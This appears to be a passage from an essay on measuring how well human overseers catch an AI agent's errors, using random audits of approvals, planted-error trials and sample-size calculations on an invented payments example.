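Those 100 checks can show roughly how many wrong actions the overseer is letting through. In the invented example of 1,000 payment proposals, the overseer working under a one-sided rule approved 945. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of these at random, checks each one against the contract and the supplier, and finds four that were wrong. The estimate for all the approvals is

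945 × 4/100 ≈ 38 missed errors.

The estimate of 38 missed errors is close to the true number in the example, 35, but that is partly luck. With four errors in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.1% to 9.9%, which corresponds to about 10 to 94 missed errors. If the auditor checked 400 approvals and found 16 errors, the estimate would still be 38, but the interval would narrow to about 22 to 61.

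The company can also estimate the share of the agent's errors that the overseer missed. If it knows that 45 of her overrides were correct, the agent made about 45 + 38 = 83 errors and she missed 46% of them. With 100 approvals checked, the interval for that share runs from about 18% to 68%. This includes both of the true shares in the example, 25% without the rule and 44% with it. From an audit of this size, the company could learn that errors were getting through, but not whether the rule was responsible.

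The sample must be random, or the estimate must account for how the auditor chose it. Suppose she checks all 45 of the largest payments and finds 12 errors, then checks 55 of the other 900 payments and finds one. Each of those 55 payments represents about 16, so she should estimate 12 + 16 = 28 missed errors. If she pooled the two groups, she would count 13 errors in 100 checks and conclude that the overseer had missed 123.

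The auditor should reach her own verdict before she reads the overseer's reason, because a bad decision can come with a persuasive explanation. She should sample from everything the agent did, not just the actions it asked permission for. Otherwise, if an overseer switches off the approval prompts, the audit will miss errors in the actions the agent no longer asks about.

### Why the override rate is not enough

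The override rate can't replace the audit, although companies will be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to calculate. If the rate falls from 10% to 5.5% in the quarter after a reasons rule begins, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different responses. The audit and planted errors (wrong proposals that the company inserts on purpose) can help distinguish them.

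| Why the override rate fell | Errors among the agent's completed actions | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | Fall | Unchanged |
| The overseer rejects fewer right proposals | Little change | Unchanged |
| The overseer lets more wrong proposals through | Rise | Falls |
| The overseer has switched off some prompts | Rise | Falls, because some never reach her |

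In practice, several of these will happen at once. The company may upgrade the agent in the same month the rule begins, so that the agent makes fewer errors while the overseer catches a smaller share of them. The audit might then show no change. The company could still detect the overseer's decline with planted errors, because it controls how many there are and how hard they are to spot.

Comparing one quarter with the next also leaves the company without a control group. As the antibiotic trial showed, the company could then easily credit the rule with a change that would have happened anyway.

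### A randomised test with planted errors

Airports already plant errors to keep security staff alert. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes, adds pictures of fictional weapons and other threats to the X-ray images that staff check. Because the software added the fictional threats, it can immediately show the screener whether she caught one.

A company could test its overseers by copying genuine requests from the agent and introducing a mistake into each, such as a changed account number or a customer with an open claim added to a deletion list. The mistakes should resemble ones the agent has really made, and an expert who isn't involved in the oversight should confirm that each request is wrong. If the overseer approves one, the system records a missed error and blocks the action, so no money or data is lost. Planting mistakes would be unethical with the child-abuse calls in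 Allegheny County, but a company can do it with invoices and database records.

The company then randomly assigns overseers to work with or without the rule. It should assign people instead of individual requests, because an overseer who had to explain only some overrides might carry habits from those over to the rest. If overseers from both groups share an office, it would be safer to assign whole teams.

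A third group would be valuable if there are enough overseers. After clicking "reject", they would wait about as long as it takes to write a reason, without writing one. Liu's and Goodwin's results suggest a pause or an extra step might work as well as writing. If the delay and the written reason had the same effect on overrides, the company would know the writing added nothing to the decision, though it might still want the record. A fourth group could test the sampled two-sided rule.

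How many planted errors does this take? In the invented example, the rule raised the share of errors missed from 25% to 44%. The usual approximate formula for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares missed without and with the rule. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these figures,

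n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2464) / 0.0361 ≈ 94,

or roughly 100 planted errors in each group. By comparison, detecting the same change by auditing ordinary approvals would mean telling an error rate of 2.2% from one of 3.7%. That would take about 2,050 checks in each group, or some 170 hours of work at five minutes a check.

The figure of 100 assumes that every decision is independent, which isn't realistic when the same overseer makes many of them. A careful person will catch most planted errors and a careless one will miss most, so ten decisions by one overseer tell the company less than one decision by each of ten. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

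1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of planted errors each overseer sees and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If each sees ten and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs about 180 planted errors spread over 18 overseers.

Planting more errors can't make up for having very few overseers. With ρ at 0.1, four overseers provide at most as much information as 40 independent decisions, however many errors they see. A small company could have each overseer work for some weeks with the rule and some without, in random order. This removes much of the effect of differences between them, but habits may carry over from one period to the next. Small companies that use similar agents could also pool their results.

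A rise from 25% to 44% is a large effect, but a smaller one could still matter. If the rule raised the share of wrong payments missed to only 30%, the overseer would miss four more out of 80, which would cost £2,000 at £500 each. Preventing 30 needless overrides at £50 each would save only £1,500, so the company would still lose money. But detecting a rise of five points takes about 1,250 planted errors in each group, even before allowing for repeated decisions. A result of "no significant difference" from a small trial would therefore be poor evidence that the rule is safe, and the company should look at the whole range of effects consistent with its data.

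The company also has to measure needless overrides, or it will see only the rule's possible harm. This requires proposals known to be right, such as copies of old payments that everyone has since confirmed. In the example, the overseer rejected 4.3% of right proposals without the rule and 1.1% with it. Detecting that change takes about 390 known-right proposals in each group. With the rejection rates for both right and wrong proposals, the company can work out whether the overseers' sensitivity, d′, has changed or only their readiness to object. It can also weigh the two kinds of mistake using its own costs, which it should set before it sees the results.

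Planted errors should be rare. An overseer who handles 1,000 requests a week could see two planted errors a week without noticing much difference, and would see ten in five weeks. But people may need longer than five weeks to discover which stock phrases nobody questions. A six-month trial would show whether the notes get worse and whether the effect on decisions fades.

The company should tell everyone in advance that the test includes planted errors and that it won't use the results to discipline anyone. The warning will probably make people in every group more alert, so the trial may understate how many errors they miss in ordinary work. Immediate feedback of the kind airport screeners get is good training, but it would add to that problem, so it would be better to save it until the end of the trial.

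In the group that writes reasons, the agent may read them and make fewer mistakes, a complication the medical trials didn't have. Overseers there will then have less to correct, which is a benefit of the rule but not evidence that they judge better. Planted errors test their judgment separately, because both groups get the same ones however much the agent improves. To measure the agent's improvement, the company can compare the two groups' error rates on ordinary proposals before overseers review them. The groups' agents need separate memories, or the reasons written in one group will improve the agent in the other.
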